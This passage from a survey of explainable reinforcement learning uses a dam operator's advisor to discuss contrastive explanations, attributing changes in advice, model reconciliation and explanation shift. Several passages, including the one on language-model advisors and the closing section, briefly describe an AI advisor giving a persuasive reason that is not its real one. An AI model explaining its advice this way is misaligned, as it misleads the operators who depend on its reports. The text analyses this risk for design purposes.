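The minimal explanation doesn't include the margin, so a designer should display it separately. An operator who distrusts the storm forecast would want to know it. If the margin is 16, releasing stops being the better choice when the system has overestimated its benefit to the town by more than 16 points.

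The dam operator also can't tell from a score of −40 for flooding how high the river will rise. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 16 works that explain an action by the situations it should lead to and 10 that explain it by the expected rewards. The operator could use both kinds of explanation. If the system predicted that the river would peak at 3.1 metres instead of 3.8, she could compare those levels with past floods, and the points would show how much weight the system gave to that 70-centimetre difference.

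### Learning the separate scores correctly

The separate scores are misleading if the system learns each one in isolation. Juozapaitis and colleagues demonstrate this with an older method called HRA, which calculates the score for each goal as if all later decisions will serve that goal alone. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stood next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the game. Walking into the wall appeared to keep both gold and treasure available, because the score for gold included gold the agent could fetch before the game ended, and the score for treasure included the treasure it could still take later.

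An advisor at the dam could overrate holding water for the same reason. It would calculate the flood score as if it were going to empty the reservoir later, and the supply score as if it weren't.

Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every score assuming that the next action will be the one with the highest total. They prove that this leads to the best policy and the correct score for each goal when the software can store a separate value for every situation and action. The proof doesn't cover the neural networks that large problems require, but the networks in their grid world came very close to the correct scores.

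Separate scores can also expose a policy that pursues the wrong goals. In a simulated Moon landing, the reward included extra points for approaching the landing pad and for flying slowly. Designers often add such points to speed up learning. Near the ground, these points determined the policy's actions, although the danger of a crash should have. A developer can fix this problem before release. If it appeared in a cockpit, the pilot would have good reason to distrust the advice, even if the recommended action was right.

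These demonstrations were for experts, but *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether separate scores help people without AI training understand a system. The study showed 124 participants the decisions of an agent in a simple strategy game. Some also saw a bar for each goal's score, some saw maps highlighting the objects that most affected the scores, some saw both, and some saw neither. Participants then described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

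Only the group with both kinds of explanation did significantly better than the group with neither. When the researchers compared everyone who had seen bars with everyone who hadn't, the bars also made a significant difference, while the evidence that the maps helped was weaker. Eight participants noticed that the agent greatly overestimated the danger of hitting its own side, and all eight had seen the bars. The agent had made random moves while learning, and its scores still accounted for random moves it no longer made.

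More information also had drawbacks. Participants had to predict the agent's choice at 14 points in the game. At three of these points, the group that saw both explanations predicted worst and the group that saw neither predicted best. The group that saw both also accounted for 63% of the cases in which time ran out. This supports showing only the goals that decide a comparison, though the experiment didn't test such a shortened explanation.

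### "Why?" and "why not?"

A comparison is useful to the operator only if it includes the action she has in mind. The system in *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) lets people choose that action. It controls the character in a clone of Super Mario Bros., and a player can pause the game and ask about any decision.

If the player asks "why?", the system compares its chosen action with the second-best one, which it finds by simulating the next two seconds of the game. If the player asks "why not?" about another action, the system compares its choice with that action and looks for a change in the situation that would make it take that action instead. In one example, the system answered that jumping right would bring no progress and would be worse in the long run, but that it would jump right if there were a pipe in a particular square.

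At the dam, the answer to "why not hold?" might be that the reservoir would fill by 14:00, and that the system would advise holding if the inflow forecast for noon were below 290 cubic metres per second. This gives the operator a figure to watch after she has decided, and it covers the last item on her list at 09:00, which was what would reverse the advice again. But the answer is less useful if the change the system finds is unrealistic. Rain and inflow rise together, so a case where only one of them falls may never occur.

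Thirteen people with no expertise in reinforcement learning used the system to find and repair faults in the character's behaviour. Twelve got the character through a level it had been failing, and eight made every change they wanted. Nine preferred to ask only "why not?" questions. When asked which part of the comparisons helped most, participants most often chose the change that would make the system take their action. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed to the repairs.

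The system converts probabilities into words and describes anything with a chance of 10% or less as "impossible", which would be dangerous in an advisor. At the dam, it would call a flood in the town "impossible" when the chance was 8%. The operator needs the number, or at least a more accurate word.

Research on agents with explicit beliefs, goals and plans supports letting the user name the alternative. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports that explanations limited to a contrast were significantly shorter than full ones, and that the typical contrastive explanation did not get longer as the full ones did. People who received contrastive explanations reported more trust, better understanding and more confidence that the system was correct, though these are opinions rather than test results. The paper warns that the contrast must match what the user expected, and suggests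 asking the user to specify it.

A stricter test is whether people can use an explanation to predict what a system will do next. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses this test with a simulated search-and-rescue team. After a "why not?" question, participants saw a map with a failed task and the conditions that had prevented its completion, then had to predict the outcome on another map. They answered more questions correctly with the paper's new explanations than with an older kind. The paper suggests this was because the new ones distinguished between certain and uncertain conditions.

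### Situations in which the advice would differ

Software can also look for a complete situation in which the policy would act differently. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic tested four methods for this on a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations. The policy decides which station should send bikes to which other station, and how many. From 306 situations, the researchers picked the 100 in which the choice of action mattered most.

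All four methods found an alternative for 99% of these situations. One method learns from recorded data which situations usually go with each action. It needed about 16 hours of training and then less than a millisecond per explanation, but 18% of the situations it produced were impossible, for example because a station held more bikes than it had room for. The other three methods search the simulator for situations that different actions could lead to. They produced no impossible situations, but took about 35, 71 and 191 seconds per explanation on average.

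Even an explanation that takes 191 seconds is probably fast enough at the dam, but not in a cockpit emergency. An instant explanation doesn't help there either if it describes an impossible situation.

A forward search shows how future actions could lead to a different decision, while a backward search shows which past actions would have led to one. At the dam, a backward search might show that the advice would now be to hold if the dam had been releasing water since midnight. Knowing this might improve the next decision, but the operator can't act on it at 09:00. The researchers also accepted any situation in which the policy chose a different action, so their results don't show how well the methods would answer a question about a particular alternative.

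### ADESSE, an advisor that predicts and then recommends

In *ADESSE*, Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues (2024) developed explanations specifically for a system that, unlike the agents described so far, advises a person, and does so repeatedly as a situation changes. One part of the system predicts what will happen next, and the other uses the prediction to recommend an action.

In the main example, the person drives a taxi in a city divided into a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Every ten minutes, a neural network predicts the number of pick-up requests in each square, based on recent requests, the weather, the time and other inputs. A learned policy then uses these predictions and the number of available taxis to recommend where to drive. The driver can follow the advice or go elsewhere.

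The explanation has three parts:

- a list of the inputs that contributed most to the predicted requests in a square that the driver selects, ranked with SHAP
- a coloured map with an index for each square, which summarises the information the policy receives
- an arrow in each square, which shows what the policy would recommend if the taxi were there

The most useful idea in the design is to explain the prediction separately from the recommendation, because a person who gets one explanation of the whole system can't tell which part to dispute. A driver who knows that a concert has been cancelled can see that the prediction is wrong and ignore the advice based on it. The dam operator could accept the inflow forecast and reject the recommended release, or the other way round.

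### How the taxi index works

The index combines two ratios. The first is the number of requests in a square divided by the number of taxis there. The second is the number of requests in the square divided by the average number per square. Schleibaum and colleagues weight the first ratio at 0.75 and the second at 0.25.

Suppose the system predicts 800 requests across the 400 squares, an average of 2 per square. Two of the squares might then score as follows:

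| | Square A | Square B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted requests | 6 | 4 |
| Available taxis | 3 | 1 |
| Requests per taxi | 2 | 4 |
| Requests compared with the average | 3 | 2 |
| Index | 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25 | 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5 |

Square B ranks higher despite having fewer requests because a driver there has less competition. A driver can understand this at a glance, which would be hard with separate maps of requests and taxis.

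The index works poorly for squares without taxis. To avoid dividing by zero, Schleibaum and colleagues give these squares an index of 0, the lowest possible. A square with ten waiting passengers and no taxi would therefore appear in the darkest red, like a square with no passengers, although it may be the best place in the city for a driver to go.

The map also doesn't show the driver how uncertain the predictions are, even though errors of average size can reverse the order of two squares. On test data, the predicted number of requests was wrong by 1.26 per square on average. If square A had 1.26 more requests than predicted and square B had 1.26 fewer, their indices would be about 2.7 and 2.4, and square A would rank higher.

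Finally, the policy doesn't use the index, which comes from a formula the designers wrote. The index summarises the policy's inputs in terms a taxi driver can understand, but the policy may weigh requests and taxis differently. A later section covers whether an explanation gives the system's real reasons.

### What the arrows leave out

The arrows come directly from the policy, and their shade shows how much the choice of action matters in each square. Schleibaum and colleagues measure this as the difference between the highest and the lowest Q-value. A dark arrow therefore means that the recommended action is much better than the worst one, though it may be only slightly better than the next best.

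Suppose three possible moves score 50, 49 and 10. The arrow is dark because the gap between best and worst is 40, but the driver would lose only one point by taking the second move. With scores of 50, 30 and 25, the arrow is lighter because the gap is only 25, but taking the second move would lose the driver 20 points. The margin between first and second would be more useful than the gap between best and worst, because a driver who doubts the advice is probably considering a sensible alternative, not the worst move.

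An arrow in another square shows where the policy would send a taxi already in that square. It doesn't explain why the driver shouldn't go there, because it doesn't show what would happen on the way or how much worse that move would be.

Like the dam's screens at 06:00 and 09:00, ADESSE's map shows only the present, not what has changed since the last one.

Schleibaum and colleagues also assume that the advisor is not deceptive and that it is rational, meaning that it tries to maximise its expected reward. That simplifies the problem, but a person most needs an explanation when the assumption is wrong, or when the reward leaves out something the person cares about. For instance, a taxi driver might want to end the shift near home, which the system's reward does not include.

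### The ADESSE user study

In the user study, 28 people played the taxi driver in a game. Each played twelve steps with ADESSE's explanations and twelve with explanations from LIME, and half of them started with ADESSE's. At every step, the LIME version showed five maps of how much each input in each square had affected the advice.

People rated ADESSE's explanations higher on all seven questions, including how understandable, complete and actionable they were. They also took about 27% less time to choose an action. Both results were statistically significant.

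The evidence that ADESSE improved decisions was weaker. Participants earned an average of 98.2 points with ADESSE and 90.2 with LIME, but the p-value was about 8%, above the 5% threshold the researchers had set. In the abstract, they still list a higher reward among their findings, but in the body of the paper they say only that the data partly support it.

Nobody played without an explanation, so we can't tell from the study whether ADESSE's explanations are better than none. Five detailed maps at every step may well be a burden, so people could have done better with ADESSE only because it burdened them less. A third round with only the advice would have settled this. The researchers also recorded how often people followed the advice, but they don't give the figure in their results section. To reveal overreliance, they would need to give separate figures for good and bad advice.

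### Answering questions in ordinary language

The methods so far require someone to know which tool to use for which question. In TalkToAgent, Kim and colleagues' system for the four water tanks, an operator types a question, and a language model selects a tool, runs it and describes the result in words. For a question about influence, it runs SHAP; for one about expected results, it splits the Q-value by goal and by time; and for one about an alternative, it simulates the alternative and compares the outcomes.

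The alternatives can be quite vague. An operator may ask why the system doesn't act more cautiously, without saying what that means in volts. The software then makes each new setting move only part of the way towards the original plan:

new setting = previous new setting + α × (planned setting − previous new setting)

Suppose the plan at the dam is to raise the release from 100 to 200 cubic metres per second all at once. With α = 0.3, the release would instead be 130 after one step, 151 after two and about 166 after three. The system could simulate this slower increase and show the operator whether the reservoir would still have enough room when the storm arrives.

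An operator can also propose a different rule altogether, such as a controller that is either fully on or fully off. The language model writes the rule as a program, other copies of the model check and correct it, and the simulator runs it.

In one example, the water level in a tank sometimes moved away from its target before moving towards it, which looks like a mistake. Kim and colleagues simulated what would happen if the controller did the opposite. Control of the first tank improved immediately, but control of a second tank and of the system overall got worse. This comparison shows an operator why the strange behaviour was sensible, which a list of important inputs wouldn't.

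With GPT-4.1 and a few examples in its instructions, the system selected the right tool for 97.5% of 90 test questions. With the smallest model Kim and colleagues tried, the figure was 88.7%. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, and real operators may ask less tidy ones. The researchers also judged the quality of the explanations, without testing them on operators. The method depends on an accurate simulator, because a simulator error affects every alternative the method compares.

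### When the advisor is itself a language model

In TalkToAgent, the language model describes advice that comes from another system. A language model can also be the advisor itself, reading the situation and writing a recommendation. It may not calculate a Q-value for any option. If the operator asks "why not hold?", the model can write a convincing comparison even if it didn't compare the options before making its recommendation.

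Testing such an advisor with altered situations is also harder, because a reservoir policy chooses from a known set of releases, while a language model produces text, and two different texts can recommend the same action. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) shows the problem with methods that consider only the words. Suppose an agent has chosen "action 2", and a researcher wants to know what it would have done if a lion had been approaching. A word-based method makes "action 2" more likely in the new situation because the agent wrote it before, regardless of what action 2 now means. The paper's method compares the meanings of actions instead, so evidence that the agent was cautious makes other cautious actions more likely.

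For the dam, a designer should therefore translate the model's text into a specific action, such as "release 100 cubic metres per second", and then compare actions rather than sentences.

The instructions can also affect the advice. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) studies agents that receive a goal in ordinary language, turn it into actions and report the outcome. It develops a method, with statistical guarantees, for estimating what would have happened if the person had asked for something else. An operator who asked the advisor to "protect the town" could estimate whether "protect the town and keep the summer supply" would have led to a smaller release. This would show her the values behind the advice, some of which came from her own wording. Such guarantees usually depend on new cases resembling earlier ones, so they would be weakest in an unprecedented storm.

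Researchers have also started to train language models to write explanations that improve people's decisions. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. They gave people explanations that pointed out features to look for but didn't give the answer. With ordinary explanations, people were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, although the models that wrote them were good at the task.

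The researchers used 21,263 of these judgements to train a program that predicts how people will respond to an explanation. They then rewarded a language model for explanations that the program predicted would lead people to the right answer. In a new randomised experiment, people who saw these explanations were right 63.7% of the time, which beat the other training methods by 8 to 12%. Those methods are a fairer comparison than the original 51.3% because they were tested in the same experiment.

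It would be hard to train an advisor's explanations this way. Shu and colleagues knew who had written each text, so they could tell which judgements were right. But after a flood, people can only estimate, using a simulator, what would have happened if the operator had held the water. The method also rewards any explanation that leads people to the right answer, even one that has nothing to do with how the system reached its advice.

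## How can a system explain why its advice has changed?

At 06:00 the dam's advisor recommended holding, and at 09:00 it recommends releasing. What the operator should do besides opening a gate depends on why the advice changed, and there are at least five possible reasons:

| What changed | Example at the dam | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The storm has moved towards the reservoir | Judge the new advice on its merits |
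| A measurement | A technician has corrected a gauge that read too low at 06:00 | Review other decisions that relied on the gauge |
| The forecasting model | The water authority installed a new version at 08:00 | Find out what the old version would advise with the same data |
| The costs or goals | A manager has raised the cost the advisor assigns to a release | Ask the manager for the reason |
| The operator's own action | She has already released enough water | Close the gates |

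The last case is easy to misread. Suppose she opens the gates at 09:10, and at 11:00 the advice goes back to holding. She might conclude that the storm was a false alarm and react more slowly to the next one. To prevent this, the software can estimate what it would now advise if she had left the gates closed.

Several of these changes can happen at once. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes the same difficulty at banks that forecast credit losses. The loans, economic scenario, models, business assumptions and managers' manual adjustments may all change between two forecasts, and a risk manager has to explain a single difference in the result.

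### The reservoir calculation

These figures are illustrative and much simpler than those for a real reservoir. If water flows over the top of the dam (overtopping), the damage counts as a loss of 100 points. Releasing water prevents overtopping but counts as a loss of 20 points. Holding the water loses nothing unless the dam overtops, so its expected loss is 100 times the risk of overtopping. Releasing is therefore better once that risk exceeds 20/100, or 0.20.

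The risk was 0.05 at 06:00 and is 0.30 at 09:00. Two inputs have changed, the rain forecast and the reading from a river gauge. The software can repeat the calculation with every combination of old and new values:

| Rain forecast from | Gauge reading from | Risk | Expected cost of holding | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | 06:00 | 0.05 | 5 | Hold |
| 09:00 | 06:00 | 0.18 | 18 | Hold |
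| 06:00 | 09:00 | 0.12 | 12 | Hold |
| 09:00 | 09:00 | 0.30 | 30 | Release |

If the software changes the forecast first, the forecast raises the risk by 0.13, from 0.05 to 0.18. If the software changes the gauge reading first, the forecast then raises the risk by 0.18, from 0.12 to 0.30. The forecast's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.155. The gauge reading adds 0.07 if it changes first and 0.12 if it changes second, so its Shapley value is 0.095. The two Shapley values add up to the total increase of 0.25.

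The advisor could correctly report that the forecast accounts for 62% of the increase in risk, but the operator would probably conclude that the forecast changed the advice. The forecast alone would have raised the risk only to 0.18, which is below the 0.20 threshold, so it isn't enough to explain the change.

In a revert test, the software puts one changed input back to its old value and checks whether the advice goes back too. The risk is 0.12 with the old forecast and 0.18 with the old gauge reading, and in both cases the better action is to hold. The advice to release therefore depends on both changes, so a faulty gauge would overturn it, even though the gauge accounts for the smaller share of the increase in risk. The gauge is also the input that the operator can send someone to check.

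A mere suspicion that the gauge is faulty shouldn't change her decision, though. Suppose the risk is 0.30 if the new reading is right and 0.18 if it is wrong. If she thinks both are equally likely, the overall risk is 0.24, and releasing is still better. Holding is better only if she is more than about 83% sure that the reading is wrong. An advisor that reports "this advice depends on the gauge" should also report how sure she must be that the reading is wrong before ignoring it.

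### Order of arrival, and causes that hide each other

A simple log could mislead her in a different way. If the forecast arrived at 07:00 and the gauge reading at 08:30, the log would show that the advice reversed at 08:30, and the gauge would look like the only cause. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* contrasts the Shapley value with this use of a fixed order, as when business analysts assume that prices changed before sales volumes did. If credit were assigned in order of arrival, the forecast would get 0.13 and the gauge 0.12. Those figures would be correct for that morning, but they would be different if the messages had arrived in the opposite order.

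The revert test can also miss changes that matter when more than one of them would have reversed the advice alone. Suppose the forecast alone would have raised the risk to 0.25, and the gauge alone to 0.22. Undoing either change still leaves the risk above 0.20, so testing one change at a time would make it seem that neither mattered. To catch this, the software has to undo changes in pairs or larger groups. It can also add each change separately to the 06:00 data to see which are enough to reverse the advice.

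### A change of costs

Suppose that at 09:30 a manager raises the cost of a release from 20 to 35, perhaps because campers have arrived on the riverbank. Releasing is now better only if the risk exceeds 0.35. The risk is still 0.30, so holding has an expected cost of 30, compared with 35 for releasing. The advice returns to "hold" even though the river has not changed.

A change report that covers only weather and water would list no changes, and the operator might suspect a software fault. The software should therefore test costs and goals too. Setting the cost back to 20 changes the advice back to "release", which shows that the manager's change caused the new advice. If the advisor also keeps a separate score for each goal, the operator can see which goal the new cost belongs to.

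### Was it the data or the model?

A new version of the forecasting model makes a change in advice harder to explain, because the usual methods for dividing an output among its inputs assume that the model stays the same. Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, give the example of a person whose credit score has risen sharply in a year. The person may have become richer, or the lender may have installed a new scoring model.

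Their method treats the model as one more thing that can change. It runs the old model on the new data and the new model on the old data. If f₁ and f₂ are the old and new models, and x₁ and x₂ the old and new data, the model's share of the change is

½ [f₂(x₁) − f₁(x₁)] + ½ [f₂(x₂) − f₁(x₂)]

This is the Shapley value for two causes. Suppose the dam's risk rose from 0.05 to 0.30 after the authority updated the model at 08:00, and the four runs gave these results:

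| | 06:00 data | 09:00 data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| New model | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The model's share is the average of 0.07 and 0.15, or 0.11, and the data account for the other 0.14. The 0.15 in the top right corner is probably the most useful number for the operator. With this morning's data, the old model would still advise holding, so her decision depends on whether she trusts the update.

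Explanations an operator remembers from before the update may also be out of date. *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (2022) shows mathematically that if a model's decision boundary changes, the baseline or at least one input's share must change as well. An operator who learned last month that the advisor relies mainly on rainfall can't assume it still does.

### When many inputs change

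With two changed inputs, the software needs only two extra runs. Mei and Lin show that the exact Shapley calculation for k inputs needs up to 2ᵏ − 2 runs, which is 1,022 for ten inputs and over a million for twenty. Reverting one change at a time needs only one run per input, so an advisor could do it every few minutes even if its simulator is slow.

Grouping the inputs reduces the number of runs. If twenty inputs form four groups of five, such as weather, river, equipment and costs, the software needs at most 974 extra runs. The shares generally differ from those calculated without groups, because this method averages only over orders that keep each group together. Mei and Lin therefore advise choosing the groups before looking at the results.

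Every mixed run must also describe a situation that could occur. If the advisor calculates its inflow forecast from the gauge reading, a new forecast could not occur with an old reading. Mei and Lin recommend treating such linked inputs as one, but acknowledge that this can hide interactions within the group. At the dam, if the software treated the rain forecast and the gauge as a single input called "river conditions", the operator would never learn that the advice depended on one gauge.

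The result also depends on the starting time. *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (2022) explains a current value by comparing it with the value at a stated earlier time, such as an hour or a week ago. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (2019) looks for the few measurements behind a rise in a patient's predicted risk, and the weights it gives them can depend on which rise the clinician asks about. For example, a fever might explain the rise since yesterday evening, while a blood result might explain the rise in the past hour.

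### Model reconciliation

These calculations start from the data the system had at 06:00, but the operator may believe something different, for instance if she has heard the new forecast on the radio. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a correction to the person's beliefs that makes the system's plan the best one under those beliefs too. The shortest explanation is the smallest such correction.

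The software needs two models, its own and an estimate of the person's. Each contains the current facts, the goals, and the available actions with their requirements, effects and costs. The software lists the differences between the two models. It then tries out corrections to the person's model, starting with the fewest, until its plan π costs no more than any alternative in the corrected model M:

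cost of π in M = lowest cost of any plan in M

The plan must work in the corrected model and be at least as good as any other plan the person can see there. Otherwise, she would ask why the system hadn't chosen the better one.

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this sees the robot pick up a block, tuck in its arm, drive, and put the block down, and thinks tucking in the arm is a waste of time. To justify the plan, the system only has to tell the person that the robot can't drive unless its arm is tucked in.

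At the dam, the advisor can use this method to choose what to report to an operator who has been away. Suppose eight things have changed since 06:00, including the rain forecast, the gauge reading, the price of electricity and the air temperature. Based on what the operator last knew, the risk is still 0.05. Correcting the forecast alone raises it to 0.18, and correcting the gauge reading alone raises it to 0.12, neither of which is enough to make releasing water the better choice. Correcting both raises it to 0.30, which is enough. If the other six changes don't affect the comparison, the advisor reports the forecast and the gauge reading and leaves the rest in the log. If the operator has already heard the forecast, the advisor needs to report only the gauge reading.

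This method filters changes much better than the table in the ship-defence experiments, which listed every change. How much it shortens a report depends on the problem. Chakraborti and colleagues created imperfect human models by randomly deleting parts of the system's model. In two of three standard planning problems, the explanation needed only one to three corrections out of ten. In the third, a delivery problem, it needed four or five out of five. The search can also be slow. On one problem, it took 18 seconds when the two models had three differences and nearly two hours when they had ten, although computers are faster now.

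### Explanations that a later fact can undo

The smallest explanation may stop working when the person learns something else. Suppose someone who has accepted the explanation about Fetch's arm finds out that the robot must also crouch before it drives. The plan looks wrong again because it has no separate crouching step, and the person doesn't know that tucking in the arm also lowers the body.

Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a "monotonic" explanation, which stays valid whichever of the remaining differences the person discovers later. For the Fetch robot, this explanation is that driving requires crouching and that tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch.

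The same problem could arise at the dam. Suppose a reservoir upstream has closed its outlet but will have to reopen it before the storm peaks, so the risk stays at 0.30. The smallest explanation mentions neither fact. If the operator then hears about the closure from a colleague, she may think the danger has passed and shut the gates. A monotonic explanation would include the reopening from the start. It is longer and usually takes more time to compute, but it is probably worth using for an operator who gets news from several people.

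### Do people explain things this way?

In a follow-up experiment, also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) used a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building had a current map, while its commander outside had one from before the disaster. The commander was much like an operator who has been away.

In the first part, participants played the robot and marked corrections on the commander's map to justify a route. The 12 people free to choose mostly marked every difference, while the 10 who had to use as little information as possible mostly marked only those needed to show that the route was the best. The researchers suggest that the first group marked everything because the maps had few differences and there was no time limit. Both conditions would be unusual in a control room during a storm.

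In the second part, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's route was the best one or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for an explanation usually answered correctly. But the software had each participant's exact map, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when the system has to guess it.

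A short correction may also have larger effects than the system intends. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave people a general rule, a fact and new information that contradicted them. For example, participants might read that worried people find it hard to concentrate, then read about a worried person who could concentrate. In three experiments with about 60 people each, 83%, 86% and 67% of the revisions went further than necessary to resolve the contradiction.

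The third figure is the most convincing. In the first two experiments, the researchers counted a change to the rule as larger than a change to the fact, although standard theories of belief revision allow either. In the third, they counted the beliefs people changed. In the simplest problems, people changed 2.14 beliefs on average when changing one would have been enough. So if the dam's advisor reports that one gauge was wrong at 06:00, the operator may stop trusting all the gauges. The report should make clear which readings are still sound.

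### What if the system guesses wrong about the person?

The main weakness of model reconciliation is that the system has to know what the person believes. Suppose the advisor assumes that the operator has heard the new forecast, so it reports only the gauge reading. But she was in a meeting and missed the forecast. She now puts the risk at 0.12 and still thinks holding is right, so she may reject good advice because the explanation seems too weak.

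Researchers have tried several ways around this. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes work from 2018 that looks for an explanation valid for everything the person might plausibly believe. At the dam, the explanation would mention both the forecast and the gauge, in case the operator had heard about only one. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the system proposes an explanation and learns what the person believes from her response. That could work well for an operator with hours to spare, though she would have to answer questions before getting a complete explanation.

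Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, reject the approach for changes of shift. When the outgoing worker has to write a report, the incoming worker may not have been chosen yet, so the system can't find out what that person believes. Their software instead combines the system's log with the outgoing worker's notes. It turns both into lists of facts, keeps the source of each fact, flags contradictions and removes facts that later events have made obsolete. For example, it removes the fact that a patient needs a medicine once the log shows that the patient has received it.

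The researchers tested this on 13 half-finished sessions of a game in which players looked after five patients on a simulated hospital floor. The combined reports preserved more useful information than either source alone. They also contained much less misinformation than reports by a language model that received both sources directly. Nobody continued the game from the reports, so the researchers only estimated how much the reports would help. The finished reports also didn't label the source of each fact. Such labels would have shown a reader what to double-check.

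The objection is strong for a new shift but weaker for the operator at 09:00. The advisor has a record of who she is and what it displayed at 06:00. It has no record of what she noticed, forgot or heard elsewhere. The 06:00 screen is still a reasonable starting point if the report makes that assumption explicit, with wording such as "Since you last checked at 06:00", so that she can correct it.

The system's model may also be wrong. Model reconciliation normally assumes that the person is mistaken and the system is right, but *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) points out that an explanation can instead lead the person to report an error. For example, if the advisor justifies a release by citing a gauge reading of 340, an operator who knows that a technician is testing that gauge can spot the fault, but only because the explanation mentioned the reading.

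### Explanation shift

The methods so far explain why one piece of advice changed. Over weeks or months, new data may also change how a model generally uses its inputs, even if nobody has changed the model. For example, an advisor that relied mainly on rainfall in autumn may rely mainly on snowmelt in spring. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for detecting such shifts.

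The software calculates the Shapley values of the inputs for each case in a reference batch and in a new batch. It then trains a classifier to tell the two batches apart, as in the detection method described earlier, but uses these values instead of the raw data. If the classifier does better than guessing, an explanation shift has occurred, and the classifier's weights show which inputs are responsible.

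Because it works from these values, the test ignores changes that don't affect the model. In one simulation, shifting an input that had no bearing on the outcome left the explanations unchanged. In another, two inputs each varied as before but became slightly correlated. Testing each input separately detected no change in 50,000 cases, although the Shapley values had clearly changed. At the dam, heavy rain and rapid snowmelt might each be no more common than before but arrive in the same week more often.

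The researchers also tried the test on US census data. They trained a model on Californians in 2014 to predict whether a person's commute took more than 20 minutes, then applied it to data from 2018. California showed the smallest shift and Puerto Rico the largest, with citizenship status as the main contributor.

An explanation shift doesn't necessarily mean that the advice has become worse. Amazon sells a monitoring tool that compares how inputs rank in importance during training and in use, and *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) presents a change in the ranking as an early sign that accuracy may fall. Mougan and colleagues are more cautious, because they can't predict whether accuracy will fall unless they know the correct answers for the new cases.

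Their test also can't detect a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. If a forest fire leaves the ground less able to absorb rain, the model will keep using rainfall as before, and its forecasts will be too low. And because the test compares batches of cases, it can't explain a single reversal at 09:00. It is better suited to a seasonal warning, such as "This month the advice depends far more on snowmelt than it did in the records used for training."

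### Advice that stays the same

Mougan and colleagues give a simple example in which a model's reasons change but its results don't. The model adds two inputs, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. If the inputs swap ranges, the totals follow the same pattern as before, so someone monitoring only the totals would miss that most of each total now comes from the other input.

Suppose the storm at the dam weakens by noon, which would lower the risk from 0.30 to 0.16. But a gate has also jammed, so the dam couldn't release water as quickly later, and this raises the risk back to its 09:00 level of 0.30. The advice is still to release, but the operator now needs a repair crew. If the crew frees the gate, she can stop releasing.

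A change in the facts the advice depends on is therefore a better trigger for a new explanation than a change in the advice or the risk estimate. At 09:00, undoing the new forecast or the new gauge reading would have reversed the advice, while at noon, freeing the gate would reverse it. The software can repeat the revert test regularly and alert the operator when the list of decisive facts changes.

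Repeating the same advice is unlikely to alert the dam operator. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated how likely it was that a person in a photograph was over 21, then received an AI's verdict of "over 21" or "under 21". They hardly changed their estimates when the verdict confirmed what they already strongly believed. Guessing ages is very different from running a dam, but an operator who already intends to release water probably won't learn much from seeing "release" again.

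### Advice that flips near a threshold

The opposite problem occurs when the advice changes although almost nothing else has. If the risk is 0.19 at 13:00, 0.21 at 14:00 and 0.19 at 15:00, the advice goes from "hold" to "release" and back. At 14:00 the expected loss is 21 for holding and 20 for releasing. These opposite instructions differ by only one point in expected loss, which is far less than the likely error in the forecast.

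The revert test can make a small change look more important than it is. Suppose a heavier rain forecast has raised the risk from 0.05 to 0.19, and a tiny correction to a level sensor then raises it to 0.205. Undoing the correction brings back "hold", so the test identifies the correction as decisive, but it is decisive only because the risk was already so close to the threshold. The advisor should show the margin next to the cause: "The two options are almost equal, and a small sensor correction has changed the recommendation."

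Showing a probability would also help. An operator who sees the risk move from 0.19 to 0.21 can tell that little has changed, which isn't clear from a switch from "hold" to "release" alone. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* lists a calibrated probability, a confidence category and an explanation among the alternatives to a one-word verdict, and notes that the best format may depend on the decision and on what the person already knows.

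Designers can also make the advice flip less easily. The dam's advisor could switch to "release" only when the risk rises above 0.22, and back to "hold" only when it falls below 0.18. Under the original costs, this would add at most two points to the expected cost at any moment, and it would spare the operator from opening and closing gates every hour. But the advice would then depend partly on earlier advice. At a risk of 0.20, it would be "release" on a day when the risk had been falling and "hold" on a day when it had been rising, even with identical data on both days. The explanation would have to include the switching rule, because no difference in the river would account for the different advice.

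## How can one tell whether an explanation is true?

Suppose that in April the dam's advisor recommends releasing water and gives the approaching storm as its reason. The operator checks the forecast, agrees and opens the gates. But the advisor learned from records in which operators usually released water in April, and it would have recommended this release even if no storm were forecast. Its advice may be right this time, but in June it could recommend holding water ahead of a worse storm.

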